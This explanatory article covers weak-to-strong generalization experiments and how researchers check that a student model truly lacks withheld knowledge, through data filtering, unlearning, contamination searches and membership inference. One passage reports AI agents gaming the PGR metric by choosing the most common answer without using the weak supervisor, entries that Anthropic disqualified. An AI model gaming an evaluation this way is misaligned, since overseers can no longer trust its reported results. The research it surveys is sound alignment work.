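# Verifying that a strong student model lacks the knowledge it is meant to lack

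## Why do weak-to-strong experiments withhold knowledge from the student?

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a capable AI model on labels from a less capable one, then measure how far the capable model outperforms its teacher. This imitates a problem that people may face with AI systems that know more than they do. Developers shape chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters compare answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rater facing a million lines of intricate code, who cannot reliably judge whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

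Before a weak-to-strong experiment starts, the strong student has usually been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which may contain the answers that its weak teacher is not supposed to know. The student may then score well by doing little more than recalling them. One remedy is to withhold that knowledge from the student, but the experimenters then have to show that the student lacks it.

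### Some terms

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Its *weights* are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it predicts. During *pretraining*, developers repeatedly adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting each next token in a huge body of text. *Fine-tuning* is a much shorter round of adjustment on a chosen set of examples, such as questions with labelled answers. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so unlike the weights, they change with every question. *Prompting* means writing instructions or a few worked examples into the input, which doesn't change the weights.

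What a model learned in pretraining is stored in its weights, where nobody can look it up like an entry in a database. Researchers therefore have to test for a given piece of knowledge indirectly, by examining the training text, the model's answers, its activations, or its behaviour under further training.

### The experiment

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, had no superhuman model to practise on in 2023, so they moved the whole arrangement down a level. A small model stood in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system. Suppose that the task is to judge proposed answers to simple science questions as right or wrong. The experiment then runs like this:

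1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on questions with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. It does better than chance and still makes plenty of mistakes.
2. They give the weak supervisor a fresh set of questions and record its verdicts. These verdicts, errors included, are the weak labels.
3. They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
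4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, which stands for the best that this model can do at the task.
5. They score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on a separate set of questions, using the correct answers.

The result of interest is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor gets 60 percent of the test questions right, the student 72 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent, the student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, notes in its write-up of a replication that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, including the errors, would get 0. The PGR is negative if the student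 does worse than its supervisor.

Researchers have the correct labels in these experiments. Someone overseeing a superhuman system would not have them, and so could not compute the ceiling or the PGR.

Fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's verdicts, and with unlimited data and training it should reproduce the mistakes as well, so a PGR above zero needs explaining. Burns and colleagues attribute the gain to what the student already knows. A large pretrained model already represents the task well, so the weak labels only need to identify the task for the model to apply that knowledge. This is usually called elicitation. A forum post that shares the paper's title, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos, who reads past the errors because they don't fit anything the reader would consider grammatical.

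The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language datasets, including ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label, and the student recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap. OpenAI placed the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks.

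Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several chatbot replies people prefer, the PGR was usually about 10 percent. Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train chatbots, so its low PGR is important.

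Later work has used the same setup. EleutherAI used a Qwen model with half a billion weights to supervise Llama 3 8B, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the scores left room for improvement. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that two researchers who spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset reached a PGR of 0.23, while nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). One of the agents' methods brought no significant gain when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure.

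Some of the agents also found ways to score well without weak supervision. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the strong model pick that answer without consulting the weak supervisor. Although Anthropic disqualified such entries, they illustrate a general limit of the PGR, which measures how much the student gained but not where the gain came from.

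### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the gain might come partly from what they called "pretraining leakage". Their students had been pretrained on text written by people, which covers most of what the test datasets ask about. For example, the team thought it highly likely that the pretraining data of the GPT-4 series included questions similar, in some form, to the simple science questions in the SciQ dataset. The student had therefore probably been trained on human-level answers before it was trained on weak labels. A superhuman model could not have learned superhuman answers this way, because no person could have written them down. It might instead have acquired the relevant ability through reinforcement learning, or from patterns in data that contain no demonstrations of it. Such abilities may be harder to draw out, in which case the 2023 results are too optimistic.

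The paper contains some evidence that the students' knowledge lay close to the surface. On seven of the language tasks the team compared fine-tuning on correct labels with a prompt containing five correctly labelled examples. For small models the prompt did poorly. For the largest it became competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Five examples can hardly teach a subject, so most of what the model needed must have been there already. This fits leakage, though it also fits a tamer explanation, that large models are simply better at inferring any task from a handful of examples. Burns and colleagues conjectured that leakage flatters prompting more than fine-tuning, and they asked for later work to study and mitigate the problem. (They also offered one vision experiment, with a student that saw no labels in pretraining, as a proof of concept that elicitation can work without leakage.)

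The forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* argues that if the student improves on its supervisor by falling back on the closest thing in its pretraining data, then the method can achieve roughly the best performance found in that data and no more. In many fields, that is the level of the best human experts. The post allows that there may be another way to exceed this level, since the network architecture has tendencies that help it generalize to questions nobody has asked before.

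Recent research confirms that weak-to-strong generalization depends in large part on what the student learned in pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B at successive stages of pretraining, and used each as the strong student on tasks of judging helpfulness and harmlessness. With the earliest snapshots, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, the student essentially failed to surpass its supervisor. Later snapshots succeeded, and the improvement eventually levelled off. The design favours this result somewhat, because the team froze the network and trained only a linear layer on top of it, so the student could draw only on what it had learned in pretraining. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved for a simplified model that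 training on a weak supervisor's outputs can bring out pretrained knowledge of the task while preserving the student's other abilities. Their proof assumes that the student has the relevant pretrained knowledge.

It is still unclear exactly what pretraining contributes. It may expose the student to the answers or close paraphrases of them, or it may teach concepts and habits of inference that let the student work out answers it has never seen. Gains from having seen the answers are weak evidence about superhuman systems, whereas gains from inference might carry over to them. An ordinary pretrained student's gains combine both kinds, and the PGR cannot separate them.

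Researchers withhold knowledge from the student to separate the effect of recall from the effect of general competence. They choose some target knowledge (the facts, answers or skill that the student should not have), keep it from the student while leaving its general competence intact, and run the same experiment again. If the student still overtakes its supervisor, recall of the target knowledge cannot be the reason, provided that the knowledge really was missing, and "missing" can mean more than one thing.

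A weaker precaution is to choose test questions whose answers the student cannot have memorized. Wen and colleagues say they made sure their datasets could not be solved just by memorizing pretraining data. This guards against recall of particular items, but less against familiarity with the task itself, since the web is full of people checking one another's mathematics and arguing over which of two replies is better.

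### Ways to withhold knowledge

There are four main ways to get a student that lacks the target knowledge:

- With data filtering, developers remove documents on the target subject before pretraining begins, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did with text bearing on biological threats.
- With unlearning, they pretrain the model on everything and afterwards apply further training that is meant to remove the target knowledge.
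- With new facts, they leave the model as it is and test it on things that somebody invented for the experiment, or that came to light after its training data ends.
- With old text, they train a model only on documents from before a certain date and test it on what came later, an approach open to users of talkie, the 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on English text from before 1931.

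The people who built these models mostly had other purposes. O'Brien and colleagues wanted openly released models that resist conversion to dangerous uses, and Levine and colleagues wanted to study forecasting and invention, among other things. A weak-to-strong experiment needs the same kind of model, but it also needs the model to be strong in every other respect, and the methods differ in how well they achieve this. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* showed no loss of unrelated abilities. A cutoff date removes much more than the target knowledge. Talkie lagged behind a twin with the same architecture trained on modern web text, and on tests of knowledge, excluding questions that made no sense from the standpoint of 1930 only closed about half the gap.

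All four methods leave open whether the knowledge is really missing. O'Brien and colleagues filtered with a keyword blocklist, and their stricter version removed 8.42 percent of all pretraining documents. But filtering can miss fragments, because a document about something else can still contain a useful sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, whose training documents were in English, picked up basic French from stray phrases quoted inside them. They therefore filtered out medical content token by token. Their largest models scored around chance on two medical examinations, and predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. These results show that the models had very little medical knowledge, but don't prove that they had none.

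Unlearning has a worse record. According to Rathi and Radford, current methods fail after a few steps of fine-tuning meant to recover the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that existing safeguards withstand at most several hundred steps. Such quick recovery suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the weights.

An invented fact has the advantage that no earlier document can report it, but the student may still guess it from related things it learned. Whether a real discovery is new to the student depends on when the student's training data ends, and Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that a model's reported cutoff can differ from its effective one.

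Later knowledge can reach even models trained on old text, which should be the cleanest case. Levine and colleagues describe such models as "contamination-free by construction", but their announcement reports that an earlier, smaller talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A historical collection can include modern documents with wrong dates in their records, and old books with recent introductions or footnotes. Fine-tuning can also add later knowledge, because the usual example conversations come from modern people or modern models. Luo and colleagues took precautions at both stages for their own model, which has a cutoff of 1913. They stripped library stamps, catalogue numbers, donor notes and web addresses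 from the scanned books, and in fine-tuning they allowed only answers whose words came from a historical source text, apart from a short list of function words. They still call removing all later material from such collections a continuing challenge.

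## What does it mean for knowledge to be absent?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the absence of a fact by imagining that the fact had been different. Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, every document mentioning the date gave that year, and the developers trained a model on those altered documents in exactly the same way. If the model lacks the fact, this change should not predictably alter its weights.

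The word "predictably" matters because training involves chance. Two runs on the same text end with different weights because the starting values and the order of the documents are random. The comparison is therefore between all the weights training might produce if the answer is 1948 and all those it might produce if the answer is 1949. If both answers lead to the same weights with the same probabilities, nobody can tell from the weights which answer is correct.

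Deeb and Roger state this with *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With Y for the answer and W for the weights:

I(W; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | W)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before examining the weights, and H(Y | W) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. With two equally likely years, H(Y) is one bit. The knowledge is absent if I(W; Y) = 0, which means that even an expert with unlimited computing power could not expect to guess correctly more than half the time. If the expert could name the right year nine times in ten, at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the weights would carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the answer. Deeb and Roger wrote the definition for unlearning, with W as the weights after unlearning, but the definition applies equally to a student whose developers filtered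 its training data.

Nobody can calculate mutual information from a single model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that it is defined over the whole random process of drawing data and training a model on it. A released model is one outcome of that process, and a fact such as the WHO's founding year has only one value. Practical tests therefore have to estimate mutual information indirectly. Deeb and Roger use the model's accuracy after further training meant to bring the knowledge out. High accuracy means that the mutual information must be high, while accuracy near chance means only that it is probably low.

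The definition fits only answers that are practically impossible to guess. A model that knows what the WHO is and has a rough sense of history can rule out a founding date a million years ago without having read about it, so its weights carry some information about the answer. A document about the WHO's fiftieth anniversary in 1998 would let the model work out the exact year. Developers would have to remove this surrounding knowledge too to bring the mutual information to zero for a guessable answer, but a weak-to-strong experiment needs the model to keep most of it.

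Deeb and Roger chose test facts that nobody could realistically guess even with all the other facts and the rest of the training data. Their condition suggests a looser standard that suits these experiments better. Knowledge is absent if the weights W carry no information about the answer Y beyond what could be guessed from the rest of the training data R, or I(W; Y | R) = 0. Under this standard, a student can know that the WHO is a twentieth-century body and still lack the year. But if the rest of the data settles the answer completely, no uncertainty remains for the weights to reduce. The answer then counts as absent even when the model can work it out and state it, so derivable knowledge needs a separate category.

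A rival definition is based only on the model's outputs. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, defines the ideal result as a model whose outputs match those of a model retrained without the unwanted data. This accounts for guessing, because the retrained model would make the same guesses. But a model can meet this standard while its weights still hold the knowledge, and Ren and colleagues distinguish between methods that try to remove knowledge and methods that only suppress its effects. A weak-to-strong experiment can't rely on suppression, since fine-tuning the student may undo it.

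### Four states of knowledge

A model may fail to give an answer that it holds in some form, or give a correct answer that it has never read. It helps to distinguish knowledge that is absent, hidden, stored but not extractable in the form asked, and derivable.

Invented birthdays are a clear case of absent knowledge. Deeb and Roger generated random names and years of birth, then trained a model that had never seen them on some of the people to test whether this improved its accuracy on the others. The highest accuracy they obtained on the others was 31.2 percent, on four-option multiple-choice questions where guessing gives 25 percent. The small excess is weak evidence of any knowledge, because this was the best of their scores and each test set had only 157 questions.

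Hidden knowledge is in the weights but does not show under ordinary questioning. Rosati and colleagues construct the simplest possible case, a model with one weight, which is also its output. The weight starts at zero. One training example has a secret label Y, either +1 or −1, and all the others have the label 0. Each training step moves the weight a fraction η of the way towards the current label. The secret example moves it to ηY, and each later example shrinks it by a factor of 1 − η, so after k later examples

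W = η(1 − η)^k Y

If η is 0.1 and k is 50, the output is about +0.0005 or −0.0005. Anyone looking at the output would take it for zero. The sign still gives the label exactly, however, so the mutual information remains one full bit. (Coarse rounding of the weight would destroy it.)

Something similar happens in real networks. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then requested small blue circles, which the training set lacked. With ordinary requests, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. Either adjusting the activations along the direction for a concept such as blue or exaggerating the amount of blue in the request worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. A tester who relied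 on ordinary requests at 7,000 steps would have concluded that the models lacked the ability. These pictures were artificial, but the team saw the same thing with photographs of faces. A model that failed to produce women with hats on request over two million training steps produced them when the team adjusted its activations.

A model can also use a fact to answer one ordinary question but not another. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) cites earlier work on the "Reversal Curse", in which models trained on a relationship in only one order could not use it in the other. Such a model might name the composer when given an opera, yet fail to name the opera when given the composer. A test with questions only in the second direction would miss the stored fact. Similarly, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to plain sentences but tested with multiple-choice questions, because they aimed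 to remove the fact and not just one phrasing of it.

### Knowledge the model can work out

The fourth state, derivable knowledge, is the hardest to control by choosing training data. Treutlein and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could recover a fact from hints scattered across documents after developers had censored every statement of it. In their best-known experiment, they gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between these and familiar cities. One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. They used only familiar cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the location, and added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorized figures.

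No single document identified a city, but many distances together fix a point on the globe. When asked which city a code name stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56 percent of the time on average. They also did well on questions that required a further step. Given a choice between a typical food of the hidden city's country and foods from neighbouring countries, they put 57 percent probability on the right one. The training examples contained nothing about names, countries or food. The models combined the distances with geography from pretraining, without writing out any reasoning.

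The other tasks tested different kinds of inference:

- From individual coin flips, models picked up whether a coin landed heads 70 or 80 percent of the time, a distinction that needs at least 122 flips for 90 percent confidence. The team could tell which coin a model had trained on, from the probabilities it gave, for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.
- From pairs of inputs and outputs, models could write out simple functions such as x + 14, and even x + 883, but they struggled with more complicated ones.
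- When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, models identified the pair more often than the baseline but still did poorly.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the same documents directly into the prompt, and GPT-3.5 did worse on every task than it did after fine-tuning. This suggests that the models drew the inference during fine-tuning, rather than recalling the examples and reasoning about them when questioned. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team did little to optimize the prompts and did not let the model reason step by step.

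These experiments used thousands of tidy examples written to convey one hidden fact. Ordinary pretraining data is messier, and Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 would make such inferences in the more complex situations that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so the strongest students are likely to be the best at inferring knowledge that was withheld from them.

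Later research found other kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that in 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose the risky option in two-way choices, and that some of these models could then describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes the same group's finding that training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns inference in which a model uses facts from earlier training to interpret examples of behaviour that it meets later.

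Derivable knowledge does not spoil an experiment as pretraining leakage does, but the two can be hard to tell apart. When the talkie model, trained on text from before 1931, named the American president of 1936, leakage was the obvious explanation, because nothing written by 1930 settles who would win the 1932 election. But a good enough reasoner might derive a law of physics from older experiments. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes one stage in building a model meant to make discoveries from nineteenth-century physics. It warns that the standard version of the base model includes some data from after 1900, and the developer used a stricter base for this model. If the standard version had produced a twentieth-century result, nobody could have been confident whether it had derived the result or memorized it.

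The boundary between hints and statements is also blurry. A table of distances is a hint about a city's identity, but a mention of a fiftieth anniversary in 1998 is almost a statement of the founding date.

### Why skills do not fit the definition

The WHO example works because the date could have been different while nearly everything else stayed the same. Skills can't be varied in this way: the right way to sort a list, for example, couldn't be different without changing the rest of programming. So for a skill, there is no variable Y with which the weights could have mutual information.

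A skill also can't be divided into independent items, some of which a tester can hold back. If a model trains on the birthdays of some invented people and then gives the right birthdays for others, it must have known those already. But a model that solves new programming problems after training on others may simply have learned to program better. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of what their method can't evaluate for this reason. They also had to filter WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous subjects, because some questions tested skills and others relied on the same information as one another.

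Researchers who withhold a skill from a model usually compare models instead. Rathi and Radford divided capabilities into a set to forget, which was medicine, and a set to retain, which included biology. They wanted their model to perform as badly as possible on medicine and close to the level of an unfiltered model on the retain set. A comparison like this can show a large loss of skill but not complete absence, because medicine and biology overlap, and a model that keeps its biology can work out some medicine.

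Park and colleagues define a capability in a way that suits skills. Their image model has the capability to change a concept, such as colour, if it can produce combinations outside its training set, whatever method the researchers use to get them. The drawback of this definition is that a skill is absent only if every possible method fails, and researchers cannot try every method.

### Answers, demonstrations and competence

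Withholding too much knowledge from the student spoils the experiment. If weak supervision works by eliciting what the student already knows, it has nothing to elicit from a student with no relevant competence. At best, such a student learns the task from its supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes, much as the earliest Pythia snapshots failed to outperform their supervisors. The strong ceiling may also fall towards the supervisor's score, which leaves the denominator of the PGR close to zero.

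Knowledge can mean answers, demonstrations or competence, so an experiment has to specify which of these the student should lack. In chess, the *answers* would be the solutions to the test puzzles. *Demonstrations* would be records of strong players' games, or solutions to other puzzles. *Competence* would be the ability to see what follows from a move, which a program could also acquire by playing against itself. The experiment needs a student that lacks the answers and demonstrations but retains the competence.

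The vision experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* comes close to this. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to label 40,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. The students were two DINO models that had learned to represent images without labels for any classification task. The team froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on its activations. On 10,000 other photographs, AlexNet scored 56.6 percent. The smaller student scored 60.7 against a ceiling of 63.7, a PGR of about 0.58, and the more capable student scored 64.2 against a ceiling of 74.9, a PGR of about 0.42. So weak labels can draw out competence that developed without human answers or demonstrations, at least for recognizing objects in photographs. The more capable student closed less of its gap, but two students on one task are weak evidence of a trend.

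Most tests for missing knowledge check only whether the model knows the answers. These include Deeb and Roger's method, which needs independent facts, and a test by Luo and colleagues, who described 1,744 historical events to their models and asked for the year of each. A correct year for an event after the cutoff points to leakage. A model could fail every such question and still have read thousands of demonstrations of the task that an experimenter cares about. To rule out demonstrations, researchers have to examine the training data or, as with DINO, choose a form of training that cannot include them. Membership inference methods estimate whether a given document was in the training data. As Deeb and Roger note, a negative result does not show that the model lacks a fact, because it could have learned the fact from another document.

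Competence needs its own test, one on which the researcher wants a high score. General benchmarks measure it roughly. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, the 1913 model of Luo and colleagues scored 43.3 percent, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller model trained on modern text, scored 77.4 percent. Some of that difference may reflect unfamiliar modern wording and subjects, but a student this far behind may lack competence as well as knowledge. Ordinary questioning can also underrate a model. Park and colleagues compare this to a bilingual person who usually speaks one language, and whose command of the other goes unnoticed until they need it.

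The strong ceiling is a more direct measure because it comes from the task itself. But the correct labels used to train the ceiling model are also demonstrations, and with enough of them a model can learn to do something it couldn't do before. Freezing the network, as Burns and colleagues did with DINO, limits this problem because the labels can then only train a linear classifier on activations the network already produces.

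## Can a search of the training data show absence?

A developer who has kept the training corpus can search it for the target knowledge. Most outsiders don't have the corpus and have to infer from the finished model which texts it was trained on. Searching the corpus is much more reliable, but both methods can only find texts, and a model can learn the same fact from many different texts.

### Searching the corpus

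The usual search looks for runs of identical words. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, and developers remove training documents that share n-grams with a test question. Common phrases trigger many false alarms if n is small, but the search misses lightly edited copies if n is large. For example, changing every thirteenth word of a question leaves no 13-gram intact.

In a typical example, *FLUX* (2026), a paper describing a new pretraining dataset, compared about 62 million documents with nine benchmarks, removed the 243 it found to overlap, and called the remaining data free of contamination. But the search could only show that the data held few exact or nearly exact copies of benchmark text.

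Paraphrases are much more common. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model produces for passages, with similar lists for similar meanings. For each test question, they retrieved the closest passages from all of the fine-tuning data and a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data. They then used a language model to classify whether each passage contained the same task as the question, a broader task that included it, or the insight needed to solve it.

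The team found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the competition problems in CodeForces. They then tried published cleaning methods on the duplicates, including the 13-gram search used for GPT-3 and the search for shared runs of 50 characters used for GPT-4. No single method removed more than 6.5 percent. Together, the methods removed 10.9 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 percent of the MBPP duplicates.

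In a check against human labels, the judge missed 30 percent of the CodeForces pairs in which one task contained the other, and it accepted up to 5.5 percent of pairs that were not duplicates. With a hundred or more candidates per question, even a small rate of false acceptance could give many questions a false duplicate, so a second model checked the accepted pairs. This problem does not undermine the MBPP result, because about 40 percent of the closest matches counted as duplicates, but the CodeForces figure is less certain.

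It is also debatable whether all of these duplicates are leakage. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that any programming course might include. A student trained on this exercise has seen the answer to a test question, but it has also learned an ordinary skill that the experimenters may want it to keep.

Duplicates of test questions in training data can raise scores even on questions that were not duplicated. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. They then took half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, and fine-tuned three models on data containing duplicates of them at that rate. On the other half, these models ended up 10 to 11 points more accurate than models fine-tuned on clean data, though for Olmo 3 part of the gap arose because the clean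 model got worse during training. In a separate test, passages that only resembled the MuSR questions made almost no difference. So removing the test questions from a student's training data is not enough if paraphrases of similar questions remain.

Translation creates the same problem. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, warns that a search for overlapping text can miss translated test questions that still inflate scores. The corpus developers therefore cleaned the English documents before translating them. Spiesberger and colleagues also found verbatim copies of at least 49.5 percent of the ZebraLogic puzzles in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3, although the Olmo developers had tried to remove test questions. They have since corrected the error.

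### What a filter leaves behind

A subject such as medicine or virology has no finite list of items to search for, as a benchmark does. To remove a subject, developers use keyword lists or train a classifier to recognize relevant documents, and both methods miss some of those documents. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents includes 100,000 on the target subject. A filter that catches 90 percent of them leaves 10,000, one that catches 99 percent leaves 1,000, and one that catches 99.9 percent leaves 100.

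These leftovers are hard to find by checking the filtered corpus. If 1,000 remain, about one document in 100,000 is relevant. A team that reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding none of them. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, it would have to read about 300,000. Reading only the documents that the classifier almost rejected would take less effort, but it would miss relevant documents that the classifier confidently scored as irrelevant.

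The effect of 1,000 missed documents depends on how often they repeat the target knowledge. A model may learn little about any one medical fact if each document mentions a different one in passing, but it would probably learn a date that all of them state. The filter's miss rate therefore isn't enough to show whether the student lacks a particular fact.

### Testing a model without its corpus

Membership inference is the attempt to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. It usually starts from the model's *loss* on the text, which measures how badly the model predicts each successive token. Training lowers the loss on the texts it includes, so an unusually low loss is a sign of membership. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so a model may have a low loss on a boilerplate legal clause it never trained on. It may also still have a high loss on a page of surprising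 prose after training on it.

Researchers usually score these tests by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the test ranks a random training document above a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried existing methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and found that they barely outperformed guessing in most settings. They attributed this to training each model on a large dataset for only a few passes, and to the fuzzy boundary between texts inside and outside the corpus. For example, an unseen news report may share half its sentences with one in the corpus.

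Other teams had reported AUCs of about 0.8 for membership tests, but many had compared training documents with documents published after the training data's cutoff date. Newer documents differ in topic and style, so a test can separate the two groups without detecting membership. On several of these benchmarks, classifiers that did not use the language model did better than the published tests.

A stronger approach corrects for the difficulty of the text by using a reference model, which is similar to the student but known to have been trained without that text. If the student predicts the text much better than the reference model does, the text was probably in the student's training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion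 weights to test how well this could work. When they trained models in the normal way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model. The test worked better when models were trained on each text more than once. For a model with 44 million weights, two passes over half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) describe the most careful experiment so far. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and inserted new documents along the way. To choose these documents, they matched candidates in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then picked one from each pair at random. The developers' original model was a nearly ideal reference because it was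 trained on the same data in the same order, without the insertions.

Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2 percent more probable, on average, than those of its partner. This effect was clear across thousands of documents but too small to identify most of them individually. Without a reference model, the best test had an AUC of 0.566. With the ideal reference, the team's main test reached 0.767, but at a threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of unseen documents, it caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. Short, formulaic texts were easier to detect. With a threshold set for them alone, 52 percent of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange were detectable.

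A detection rate of 3.8 percent makes a negative result nearly worthless as proof of absence. If a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the student was trained on a document, a negative result lowers that chance only to about 49 percent. Detection improves considerably when the training data contains several copies of a document. On scientific papers from arXiv, it rose from 6 percent with one copy to 14 percent with two, 41 percent with four and 79 percent with eight, although each estimate rests on only about a hundred pairs.

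A test can also pool evidence from many documents. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs are enough to detect training on a collection 80 percent of the time, given unseen documents of the same kind and a close reference model. If the reference is an earlier public snapshot of the same model, the test needs 87 pairs. Anyone training a closer reference would need the corpus or something very similar, and could then search it directly.

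In the same experiment, arXiv papers that the team had never inserted became about 4 percent more probable because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. This effect was larger than the additional effect of inserting a paper. It causes false alarms in copyright investigations. It may be useful evidence in a weak-to-strong experiment, where the experimenters care about what the student learned and not which papers it learned from. However, the gain could also reflect the style and layout of scientific papers.

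Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test for whole benchmarks whose positive results are harder to dispute. A benchmark is usually a public file with its questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never trained on the file has no reason to find it more probable than any other. Oren and colleagues divide the file into about 50 blocks, and for each block i they compute

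s_i = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the questions in the given order. If the average of these differences is clearly above zero, the model has almost certainly trained on the file.

To check the test, the team trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on ordinary text plus ten benchmarks, inserting each one between 1 and 100 times. The test detected every benchmark inserted at least ten times, with less than a one in ten billion probability of such a result by chance. It detected none of the three inserted once, and in further trials the threshold was around four copies. The test finds only verbatim copies, so a model could pass after reading every question in a different order or a full discussion of the answers.

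### Missing text and present knowledge

A model can reproduce a passage that no document in its training data contains, so even a perfect text search cannot show that the model is unable to produce it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected 50-token passages that the models had memorized, meaning that a model given the first 25 tokens produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40 percent of the passages.

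The explanation was that near copies remained in the corpus. Liu and colleagues searched for near copies of a random selection of these passages and found some for every one. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share fell to about 1 percent. Much of what remained was predictable text, such as counting in Roman numerals, which is a simple kind of derivable knowledge. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a different model and found that many memorized passages were of little interest, with software licences and other boilerplate common among them.

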